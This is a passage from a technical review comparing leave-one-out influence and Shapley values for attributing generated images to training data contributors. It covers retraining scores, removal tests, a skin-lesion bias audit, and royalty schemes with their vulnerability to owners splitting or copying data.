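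If subset size explains why LOO does badly, LOO's LDS should rise with α. The first three rows of the table come from the earlier study, which measured both scores by retraining. The other rows come from the later study and compare LOO with SurrogateSHAP.

| Dataset and utility | LOO, 0.25 | LOO, 0.5 | LOO, 0.75 | Shapley, 0.25 | Shapley, 0.5 | Shapley, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, Inception Score | 17.0 | 30.7 | 13.6 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
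| CelebA-HQ, diversity | 11.9 | −1.2 | −8.2 | 31.5 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| ArtBench, aesthetic score | 2.7 | 3.7 | −1.1 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-20, Inception Score | 68.5 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-20, FID | −13.4 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 43.1 | 51.2 | 23.6 |
| ArtBench, aesthetic score | 9.8 | −0.2 | 4.4 | 52.3 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Fashion, diversity | −14.4 | −3.9 | 14.6 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 31.4 |
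| Fashion, LPIPS | −2.4 | −1.5 | −5.6 | 17.4 | 42.6 | 18.5 |

From α = 0.25 to α = 0.75, the LDS for LOO rose in only two of the eight rows, FID and fashion diversity. On FID it rose enough to exceed the LDS for SurrogateSHAP, 34.3% to 23.6%. The gap between the scores narrowed in five rows, but in three of those it narrowed because the LDS for Shapley fell more than the LDS for LOO. Larger subsets differ less from one another, so training noise probably hides more of their differences and lowers the LDS of any score.

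Subset size may therefore explain the FID results, but it doesn't explain why LOO is close to zero on ArtBench at every α. The test is still limited, because LOO measures the effect of removing one labeller or artist, while at α = 0.75 a subset of CIFAR-20 lacks five labellers and a subset of ArtBench lacks about 65 artists.

The tables contain exceptions to each paper's claim that its own method is consistently better than the others at these values of α. Besides the FID result, LOO had a higher LDS than sparsified Shapley on CelebA-HQ at α = 0.25 (11.9% against 10.1%), although the difference is well within the error.

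The Banzhaf value offers another check on how much subset size matters. Its coefficients give the best linear fit over random halves of the data, so exact Banzhaf values should do about as well as any score can at α = 0.5. But when Lin and colleagues estimated them by retraining, the LDS was only 37.1% on CIFAR-20 and 16.2% on ArtBench, compared with 70.6% and 52.3% for Shapley. The weighting of coalition sizes can hardly explain the low scores, since it favours Banzhaf here. Error in the Banzhaf estimates is the more likely cause, and if estimation error can lower the LDS this much, it could also account for much of the gap between LOO and Shapley.

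### Training noise and unequal budgets

Neither paper describes averaging the LOO scores over repeated runs, so training noise affects them directly, whereas each Shapley estimate combines hundreds of runs.

When Lu and colleagues retrained on the same coalitions with another seed, the utility changed by about 5% to 12% of its range. If the players shared that range equally, this noise would be about as large as one labeller's effect, 12 times as large as one brand's and 21 times as large as one artist's.

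The LDS results follow this pattern. LOO had some success with 20 labellers and almost none with 50 celebrities, 100 brands or 258 artists. Lin and colleagues also noticed that LOO did worse as the number of contributors grew. In their ArtBench experiment, ranking the artists by the average aesthetic score of their paintings had an LDS of 24.9%, compared with 3.7% for LOO. That heuristic has no training noise because it requires no retraining, although its LDS was only 6.9% in the later study.

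The successes with 20 labellers are uncertain because there are so few players. The correlation between a random ranking of n players and the correct one has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.23 for 20 players, so a random ranking of the labellers could easily have an LDS of 20% or −20%. The 30.7% and 34.8% for LOO are about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and the 48.3% is about two. The published confidence intervals are narrower, at ±6.1, ±0.9 and ±1.1 points, but they don't seem to include the uncertainty from having so few players.

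The LDS was −66% when Lin and colleagues estimated the labellers' LOO scores by fine-tuning without pruning. Noise alone does not account for this, because random errors would usually bring the LDS close to zero. A value this negative suggests a systematic distortion, since reversing the ranking would have made it a good predictor. One possible cause is that the fine-tuned models still generated images of the class that was supposed to be missing.

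With both scores measured by retraining, Shapley used 24 times as many models as LOO on CIFAR-20, about ten times as many on CelebA-HQ and about four times as many on ArtBench. This makes it hard to tell whether differences between their results come from noise or from the choice of score. The closest to an equal comparison is on CelebA-HQ, where Shapley values from 100 retrained models had an LDS of 19.0% at α = 0.5, against −1.2% for LOO from 51. At α = 0.25, Shapley had 3.5% with the same 100 models and LOO had 11.9%. Shapley scored higher than LOO at this α only with 300 models.

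The later study also uses different training procedures for the two scores. The LOO scores come from models trained without each player, while SurrogateSHAP never trains a model on a coalition. This should put SurrogateSHAP at a disadvantage, since the LDS tests predictions about trained models. Its high LDS is good evidence that it is a practical way to rank contributors, but weaker evidence on whether exact Shapley values would beat exact LOO scores, because a large part of its advantage may come from avoiding the noise of training a separate model for each coalition.

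### Deleting the top or bottom of each ranking

Removal tests don't require adding up scores, but most still delete several players at once. Both studies included LOO in these tests only on CIFAR-20, where each player's data is one class of photographs. In the other experiments, the researchers tested only the best-scoring method of each type.

Lin and colleagues deleted the top 40% of labellers (eight classes), as ranked by each score, and retrained. The Inception Score fell by 23.2% with the Shapley ranking and 17.3% with the leave-one-out (LOO) ranking. Keeping only the top 60% raised it by 17.0% and 9.5%, respectively. The Shapley ranking did better in both tests, but it was computed from 500 models and the LOO ranking from 21.

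Lu and colleagues deleted different shares of the classes and retrained with five seeds each time. For FID, a good ranking should produce a large rise when the top classes go and a small one when the bottom classes go:

| Classes deleted | LOO, top | SurrogateSHAP, top | LOO, bottom | SurrogateSHAP, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | +18.2% | +27.8% | +23.2% | +11.8% |
| 2 (10%) | +17.5% | +31.7% | +27.9% | +11.9% |
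| 4 (20%) | +25.1% | +32.7% | +43.1% | +17.0% |
| 8 (40%) | +29.9% | +58.7% | +82.6% | +53.6% |

SurrogateSHAP appears to win easily for both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked classes, but the LOO results are odd. In every row, deleting the classes that LOO ranked lowest did more harm than deleting the ones it ranked highest. This is especially strange in the first row, where only one class was deleted, because that is exactly what LOO measures. If the scores were accurate, deleting any other single class could not do more harm than deleting the one LOO ranked first.

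Training noise could have scrambled the LOO ranking, but a sign error would also explain why removing the lowest-ranked classes did the most harm. The paper defines the LOO score as the full model's result minus the result without the player. Lower FID is better, so if FID goes into this formula unchanged, the most helpful class gets the lowest score. A sign error is more plausible given that the LOO scores for FID had a clearly positive LDS for subsets missing a quarter of the classes, which is hard to reconcile with the removal result.

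If the LOO ranking was reversed, correcting it would swap LOO's results for the top and bottom classes. Deleting the top four classes would then raise FID by 43.1% for LOO and 32.7% for SurrogateSHAP, and deleting the bottom four would raise it by 25.1% for LOO and 17.0% for SurrogateSHAP. LOO would be better than SurrogateSHAP at finding the most important classes and worse at finding the least important. The paper doesn't discuss the reversal, so these FID results are weak evidence for either score.

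The Inception Score, for which higher is better, shows no reversal:

| Classes deleted | LOO, top | SurrogateSHAP, top | LOO, bottom | SurrogateSHAP, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | −22.0% | −20.9% | −19.4% | −19.8% |
| 2 (10%) | −22.5% | −26.6% | −16.9% | −17.2% |
| 4 (20%) | −24.3% | −31.1% | −12.9% | −12.9% |
| 8 (40%) | −29.9% | −40.0% | −10.2% | −9.4% |

Here LOO does slightly better when only one class is deleted, as its definition suggests, and SurrogateSHAP does better when two or more of the top classes are deleted. The two perform almost equally at the bottom of the ranking.

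Deleting one class lowered the Inception Score by about 20%, whichever ranking chose it, but deleting the eight lowest-ranked classes lowered it by only about 10%. The sizes of these drops may therefore partly reflect some general difference between the original model and the retrained ones. Such a difference would affect all the rankings equally, so it would not change which one did better.

The fashion experiment similarly compares SurrogateSHAP with D-TRAK, a gradient method related to LOO. Deleting the brand that D-TRAK ranked first lowered diversity by 8.4%, while deleting SurrogateSHAP's first brand lowered it by 1.2%. With ten brands deleted, the drops were 7.2% for D-TRAK and 17.5% for SurrogateSHAP. The standard deviations over five seeds were between 4 and 9 points, so neither difference is certain, but both are in the direction one would expect if LOO-type scores are better suited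 to single removals and Shapley values to larger ones.

### The hospital behind an unwanted correlation

Lu and colleagues also used SurrogateSHAP to look for the source of a fault in a medical image generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 magnified photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals and named the hospital in each caption. They took at most 1,200 images from each hospital and balanced the sample by sex and diagnosis. Even so, when they ran two classifiers on the generated images, the predictions of sex and melanoma had a correlation of 0.21.

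They used this correlation as the utility and estimated the hospitals' Shapley values from 100 coalitions, generating 256 images for each coalition. Hospital 7 ranked first. Its photographs often contained hair, which is more common in male patients and which a classifier may confuse with the dark pigment of a melanoma. Hospital 9 ranked last. Many of its photographs contained rulers, which doctors tend to place next to benign lesions, and the rulers showed no relation to sex.

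Retraining without Hospital 7 reduced the correlation to 0.0005. Retraining without Hospital 10, where sex and melanoma were most strongly correlated in the training labels, reduced it only to 0.11. Lu and colleagues infer that interactions between hospitals caused some of the correlation and that only SurrogateSHAP captured these interactions.

The experiment does not support the second part of that claim, because it has no complete LOO ranking to compare with. Each retraining without one hospital is a LOO measurement, and eight more fine-tuning runs would have completed the ranking. The LOO score is about 0.21 for Hospital 7 and 0.10 for Hospital 10, so LOO puts these two in the same order as SurrogateSHAP would if its first place for Hospital 7 is right. The two scores add up to 0.31, more than the whole correlation, which suggests an interaction between the hospitals unless it is noise.

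The gap between 0.11 and zero may be noise if the final tests used samples of 256 images, since a correlation measured on that many images has a standard error of about 0.06. The p-value of 0.00039 reported for the correlation of 0.0005 must be a mistake, because a correlation that small would need about 50 million images to reach that p-value. The case shows that a Shapley ranking can lead an auditor to a data source worth removing, and inspecting the photographs gave a believable reason for the fault.

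### How closely the rankings agree

Neither study reports the rank correlation between its LOO scores and its Shapley values. No such correlation appears to have been published for any image generator, either for contributors or for single images. The calculation would need only the two lists of scores that each experiment already produced.

In the removal tests, deleting the top eight classes lowered the Inception Score by 40.0% with SurrogateSHAP and 29.9% with LOO. The standard deviations were about one point, so the two sets of eight must have differed. Deleting the bottom four classes changed the score by −12.93% for both rankings, with the same standard deviation of 0.11, so the same four classes were probably last in both.

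A difference in LDS doesn't show that two rankings disagree. Suppose the predictions from one score have a correlation of a with the retraining results, and those from the other have a correlation of b. The correlation r between the two sets of predictions can then lie anywhere in this range:

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ a × b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For random subsets of a fixed size, r also equals the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores, at least approximately when the LDS uses ranks. On CIFAR-20 in the earlier study, the retrained scores had a = 0.706 for Shapley and b = 0.307 for LOO, so r could be anything from −0.46 to 0.89. On ArtBench the range is −0.83 to 0.87. Two scores with very different LDS values can therefore agree closely or be nearly unrelated.

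The range of possible correlations between the SurrogateSHAP and LOO scores is narrowest for the later study's Inception Score at α = 0.25, where SurrogateSHAP had an LDS of 78.9% and LOO had 68.5%. Given those figures, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.09, which is slight agreement, to nearly 1.

If someone published a correlation between the two scores for single images, it could be misleading. In Wang and Jia's classifier experiment, repeating the same calculation with new seeds gave rank correlations of 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley. Random errors of this size multiply the correlation between two scores by roughly √(0.001 × 0.038), or 0.006, so the measured correlation would be close to zero even if the true rankings were identical. A useful comparison on an image generator would have to report how well each score's rankings agree across seeds, as well as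 how well the two scores agree with each other.

### An earlier comparison of model components

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) list LOO and Shapley rankings side by side in *CopyScope*, but they rank the components of an image generation workflow rather than training data. They wanted to find which components were most responsible for output that resembled a protected work. They argued that training data is often secret, while the person who supplied a component can usually be identified.

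Zhou and colleagues used the *Mona Lisa* as their example. The five players were a base model trained on classical art (SDMv10), a component that copies the depth structure of a reference image, a small add-on trained on Leonardo's work, and the prompt words "Davinci" and "MonaLisa". Combinations without SDMv10 used ordinary Stable Diffusion instead. They generated 100 images with each combination and used FID to measure the images' distance from the painting. Nothing needed retraining, so they could evaluate all 32 combinations and calculate the Shapley values exactly.

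They report almost opposite rankings. In their LOO order, SDMv10 comes first and "Davinci" last, while in their Shapley order "Davinci" comes first and SDMv10 last. The rank correlation between the two printed orders is −0.9. But the FID values in the paper's own appendix lead to a different result. Counting a fall in FID as a gain, they give:

| Component | LOO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Depth control | 63.9 | 43.9 |
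| "Davinci" | 56.0 | 50.7 |
| SDMv10 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Leonardo add-on | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| "MonaLisa" | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 199.9 | 125.5 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is 0.8. The Shapley values add up to the total fall in FID, from 310.2 to 184.7, as they should. The LOO scores add up to much more, which is typical of components that work better together. The paper doesn't explain why the printed orders differ from the appendix, so it is poor evidence that LOO and Shapley disagree.

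Zhou and colleagues then tested which order was right. They dropped one component at a time and averaged the FID over all combinations of the remaining ones. The results matched the Shapley order, so they concluded that Shapley is more accurate.

This test could hardly have favoured LOO. Averaging over every combination that lacks a component ranks the components by their Banzhaf values, because the mean of the averages with and without a component is the same for every component. Like Shapley, the Banzhaf value covers combinations of all sizes. If Zhou and colleagues had instead removed each component from the complete workflow, the ranking would have matched the LOO order by definition.

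## Credit for artists and brands

A developer who wants to credit an artist can score the artist's images one at a time and add up the scores, or treat the whole portfolio as a single player. The choice affects leave-one-out influence and Shapley values differently.

### Adding up the scores of single images

Influence functions estimate a group's LOO influence as the sum of its members' influences. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that these sums can be wrong for clusters of similar examples, like the forty sunflower paintings mentioned earlier.

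Adding up individual effects can underestimate the effect of a group. Suppose a model with one parameter minimises the squared error on ten numbers, four 10s and six 0s. The parameter settles at the mean, 4. Removing a single 10 lowers it by 0.67, which gives a sum of 2.67 for the four 10s, but removing them all together lowers it by 4. The influence function is slightly less accurate, giving 0.6 for each 10 and 2.4 in total. For a group of k equal numbers out of n, the summed influence is (n − k)/n of the true effect. The underestimate is therefore tiny for one artist among thousands, but it would be a quarter of the true effect for one brand among four of equal size.

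Koh and colleagues tested whether the summed influences of individual training examples predict the effect of removing them as a group. They used logistic regression on five datasets, with 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The sums usually underestimated the real effects, often by a lot, but ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also constructed counterexamples in which this pattern fails. If the pattern holds for image generators, summed influences could be good enough to rank artists but not to divide money between them.

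*GUDA* provides a test on diffusion models. It compares several methods with retraining on CIFAR-10 without each of its ten classes. The utility is a lower bound on the log-probability of a generated picture. The table shows how often each method picked the same most influential class as retraining did, over 2,048 pictures:

| Method | Same top class | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning each class (GUDA) | 72.7% | 2.0 hours |
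| DAS, combined over each class | 71.6% | 35.4 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under a minute |
| D-TRAK, combined over each class | 60.9% | 30.5 hours |
| TRAK, combined over each class | 11.8% | 31.0 hours |
| Retraining | – | 207.8 hours |

The paper concludes that combining single-image scores works poorly for groups. This holds for TRAK, which did little better than chance, but DAS was only about one percentage point behind GUDA, roughly the sampling error for this many pictures. In a second test, on 16 painting styles in Stable Diffusion, GUDA identified the right style for 45.6% of pictures and CLIP similarity for 33.8%. Attribution by unlearning the generated picture was right for 4.7%, below the 6.25% expected by chance.

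### One player per owner

Treating each portfolio as one player avoids summing scores for its individual images. The artist's leave-one-out influence then depends only on which images are removed, not on how the remaining images are divided among their owners.

A group's Shapley value depends on how the other data owners are grouped, because the coalitions are made up of those groups. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used data on 442 people to predict the progression of diabetes, and grouped the people in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. For each grouping, they added up the Shapley values of the groups in each of three age bands. Each age band had the highest total under at least one grouping, although the data, the model and the utility stayed the same.

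### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose to divide the revenue from each generated picture among copyright owners. Each owner is one player, and the utility of a coalition is

v(S) = log p_S(x)

where x is the generated picture and p_S is the probability density of a model trained on the coalition's data. If φ_i is owner i's Shapley value, the owner's Shapley Royalty Share is

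share(i) = max(φ_i, 0) / Σ max(φ_j, 0) over all owners j

Suppose three owners have Shapley values of 5, 1 and −2. Dividing by their sum, 4, gives shares of 125%, 25% and −50%. Setting the negative value to zero first gives 83%, 17% and 0%. No owner then has to pay for supplying unhelpful data, but the shares no longer reflect the harm done by the third owner's data. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency loses its meaning once only ratios matter, and suggest that another semivalue might work as well.

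They tested the scheme on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt from the WikiArt collection. The base model had been trained on the collection's other artists, and they fine-tuned it with LoRA on different combinations of the four. Four artists form only 16 coalitions, so the Shapley values can be computed without sampling. The scheme gave the largest share of credit to the painter whose style the picture was in, for both original and generated paintings. When the prompt asked for a combination of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, it credited the painters whose styles appeared in the result. In a test with Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google logos, it also gave the largest share to the matching brand.

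As in the earlier test on five painting styles, recognising the style would be enough to get these results. The way Wang, Deng and colleagues estimate the probability of the target picture adds to this concern. They generate 20 pictures from random noise, calculate how probable the target is given the last denoising step of each, and average the results. These probabilities fall extremely fast with distance, so the average depends almost entirely on whichever of the 20 is closest to the target. In practice, the utility therefore roughly measures how closely the target resembles the model's other output.

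The underlying model was Stable Diffusion, whose web-scale training data almost certainly included many pictures of Van Gogh's paintings. The Shapley values cover only what the extra copies added during fine-tuning.

### Pictures that match none of the owners

Wang, Deng and colleagues also prompted the logo generator for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four brands. The four brands received nearly equal shares. The researchers consider this the right result because the images have no direct tie to any of the four, and no brand is paid disproportionately.

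An equal split is reasonable if the four brands helped equally, perhaps by teaching the model what logos generally look like. But the shares add up to 100% whether the brands together raised the log-probability by 100 or by 0.01, so an equal split can also pay brands that contributed nothing to the picture.

We can't tell from the uniform result which of these is the case, because the published shares are averages over 20 pictures. If the true values were all zero and the estimates were pure noise, each brand might get a larger share on some pictures and a smaller share on others, and the averages could again be close to 25%. The total gain, v(N) − v(∅), would be more informative. A fairer rule might pay the four brands only when this gain is clearly above zero, and in proportion to it.

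The base model for this test was trained on logos from the other brands in the collection, presumably including Coca-Cola and DHL. Those two companies' logos probably did more than any others to make these pictures possible, but neither company could receive a share because neither was a player in the Shapley calculation.

### The argument against paying by LOO

Wang, Deng and colleagues give two reasons for not using LOO to set royalties. First, two owners with nearly identical data would both go unpaid, like the two lighthouse painters, even if the model needs data from one of them. This is a strong objection. Second, LOO scores may shrink towards zero when there are many owners.

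The second reason is weaker. Shapley values also shrink when the same total gain is split among more people, and dividing each score by the sum of the scores cancels any scale factor they share. Small scores are a problem for both methods, mainly because training noise can be larger than the scores themselves. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners and warn that the shares of very small sources may be noisy. They do not report LOO shares, although calculating these would need only five of the 16 coalitions.

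### Splitting a portfolio

An owner can often raise its total Shapley share by dividing its data among several nominal owners. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack.

Take the earlier example in which the utility is the square root of the number of images, A supplies 16 images and B supplies 9. Now B registers 5 of its images under one name and 4 under another:

| | A, Shapley | B, Shapley | A, LOO | B, LOO |
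|---|---|---|---|---|
| B uses one name | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| B uses two names | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.95 |

B's share of the Shapley total rises from 40% to 44% with no change in the training data. Small batches of images receive more credit when they are added early, and B now has two chances of being added early.

Lee and colleagues prove when this works on average. They assume that all the images come from the same distribution, so the expected utility ū(s) depends only on the number of images, s. Splitting then pays if, for every s,

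ū(s + 3) − 3ū(s + 2) + 3ū(s + 1) − ū(s) > 0

A learning curve that rises steeply and then gradually levels off usually satisfies this condition. If images interact only in pairs, the left side is zero and splitting makes no difference.

With diminishing returns, splitting B's images into two halves can't raise B's total LOO score, because when one half is removed, the other makes up for part of the loss. If the halves are complementary, as with the watercolours and portraits, each has the full LOO influence of the pair, so splitting doubles the owner's total. In both cases A's LOO score stays the same, though A's percentage of the total changes.

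Lee and colleagues tested the attack on an image generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on logos from four brands, with 30 images per brand. The utility was the average log-likelihood of 20 pictures generated for a brand. They calculated the royalty shares with one player per brand, then split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10. The combined shares of Google and Sprite rose substantially. Even for the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", each received a larger share than Vodafone.

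The attack would be especially effective when shares are close to uniform. For example, four equal players have 25% each. If two of them each split in two and all six resulting players have equal shares, the two that split have 33% each and the two honest players have 17% each.

### Paying for each image's Shapley value

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose making every image a player and paying each owner the sum of their images' Shapley values. Changing the names on the images then does not affect anyone's total. They prove that this is the only rule that both satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and keeps a group's value the same however the other images are grouped.

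Summing Shapley values does not repeat the error that Koh and colleagues described, which arises when summed influences are used to predict the effect of removing a whole group. Summed Shapley values only divide the model's total gain.

For an owner with s₀ of the n images, Lee and colleagues show that the sum equals

(s₀/n) × [v(N) − v(∅)] + Σ T(s) over the coalition sizes s from 1 to n − 1

The first part credits the owner in proportion to their number of images. The correction T(s) is positive if coalitions of s images tend to have higher utility when they contain more of this owner's work than usual. In the square-root example, all images are equally useful, so the corrections are zero, and A and B receive 3.2 and 1.8 instead of 3 and 2. The remedy protects A from B's split, but it also gives less credit than before to a small owner who never cheated. Owners still have a reason to upload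 as many images as they can.

Scoring images individually also takes far more computation. Lee and colleagues reduce it by estimating an owner's total directly. For larger coalitions, they compare the effect of adding one of the owner's images with the effect of adding someone else's. The number of coalitions needed still grows at least in proportion to the number of images. Because each coalition requires another fine-tuning run, this is manageable for 120 logos but not for a large collection.

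In the logo experiment, the new shares stayed stable when Google and Sprite split their images. The definition guarantees this for exact values, so the result mainly confirms that the estimates were accurate enough.

### Copying

Unlike splitting, copying adds images to the training set. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) analyse an owner who enters exact copies of its data under extra names. They assume that returns diminish and that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original.

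In their example, an owner adds 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to a coalition of one other player, and 1 to a coalition of both others. Their formulas give these totals for the owner:

| Names used | Shapley | Banzhaf | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |

As copies are added, the Shapley total approaches 3, which is what the data would be worth if its owner always joined first. The leave-one-out total drops to zero with the first copy. The Banzhaf value seems to be a compromise, since one copy leaves its total unchanged and further copies reduce it.

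But royalties depend on shares rather than totals, as Wang, Deng and colleagues point out. For the lighthouse painters, the Banzhaf values are 3 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. If A enters a copy, A's total is still 3, but B's value falls to 1.5. A's share therefore rises from 37.5% to 46%. With Shapley values, it rises from 37.5% to 50%.

Leave-one-out (LOO) scoring discourages owners from copying their own work, but it can reward them for copying someone else's. Suppose owner A's pictures add 6 to the utility and owner C's add 2, with no overlap. Shapley values and LOO scores both give A 75% of the payment and C 25%. Now suppose C uploads copies of A's pictures under a false name. With Shapley values, A and the false name receive 3 each, so C collects 5 of the 8 units, or 62.5%. With LOO, A and the false name both score zero, so C takes the entire payment because only C's own pictures have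 a positive score.

Scoring individual images does not solve this, because the original and its copy would get the same score. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating the scores, and call a general defence against copying an open problem. Removing duplicates also requires someone to decide who owned the picture first.

### Crediting developers, prompts and builders

All these schemes divide a payment among the suppliers of training data, but a generated picture also depends on the model's developer. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a player and giving any coalition without the developer a utility of zero. In the first two-artist example, A alone raised the aesthetic score by 1.0, B alone by 0.6, and both together by 1.2. With the developer included, the Shapley values are 0.67 for the developer, 0.37 for A and 0.17 for B.

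In the experiments, the developer's share was much larger than any artist's or brand's, largely because the set-up gives the developer a veto. Under the Shapley value, a player with a veto receives exactly half of the total if the other players' contributions add up, and at least half if they have diminishing returns. LOO would favor the developer even more, since removing the developer removes all the utility.

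*Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024) divides the reward between the artist and the model by separating a picture's style from its content. The model would receive most of the reward for a space shuttle in the style of Van Gogh, because he never painted one, while the artist would receive all of it for a near-copy of one of his portraits. The calculation uses only the prompt and the model's output, without retraining, so it cannot show how the artist's pictures affected the model.

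*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) extends the list of players to training images, base models, prompts and "builder effort", which covers work such as tuning parameters and choosing the best results. The utility of a coalition is the average CLIP similarity between the pictures it can generate and the final picture. The method calculates Shapley values separately for each stage of production, then gives earlier stages less weight. With the paper's settings, a contribution three stages back keeps about 80% of its weight.

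The method also changes the Shapley formula, because unrelated pictures still have some CLIP similarity, which would give irrelevant contributors a small payment. If a contributor's own similarity to the final picture is below 0.5, the method divides that contributor's marginal contributions to the smallest coalitions by 101.

To test this, they combined a model of a man's face, a claymation style and an ancient-style base model into a picture in which the claymation was barely visible. They asked 100 volunteers to judge the contributions:

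| Contributor | Shapley | AME | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| Claymation model | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Base model | 0.234 | 0.251 | 0.270 |
| Builder effort | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.620 |

AME is closer to the volunteers' judgement for three of the four contributors. However, Shi and colleagues used human ratings to help choose the method's settings, so some agreement was expected. The volunteers also judged resemblance, not influence. The method treats the base model as a single player, so it does not divide the base model's 25% among the people whose pictures trained it.

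### Whether anyone pays this way

Paying image contributors by LOO influence or Shapley values still seems to be a proposal. Neither Wang, Deng and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues name a company or collecting society that does it. Shi and colleagues write that existing platforms, such as Bria and Civitai, mainly offer fixed fees or simple revenue shares, on terms that contributors often cannot see or verify. Their description is not taken from the companies' own contracts.

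Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest that a company calculate contributors' shares for a random sample of the pictures it sells, rather than every one, and apply the average shares to the day's revenue. This gives the right payments on average as long as the price of a picture is unrelated to who contributed to it. Contributors would still have to trust the result, since checking it means training models on everyone else's data. Shi and colleagues propose random audits, where whoever runs the calculation puts down a deposit and loses it if an audit finds cheating.
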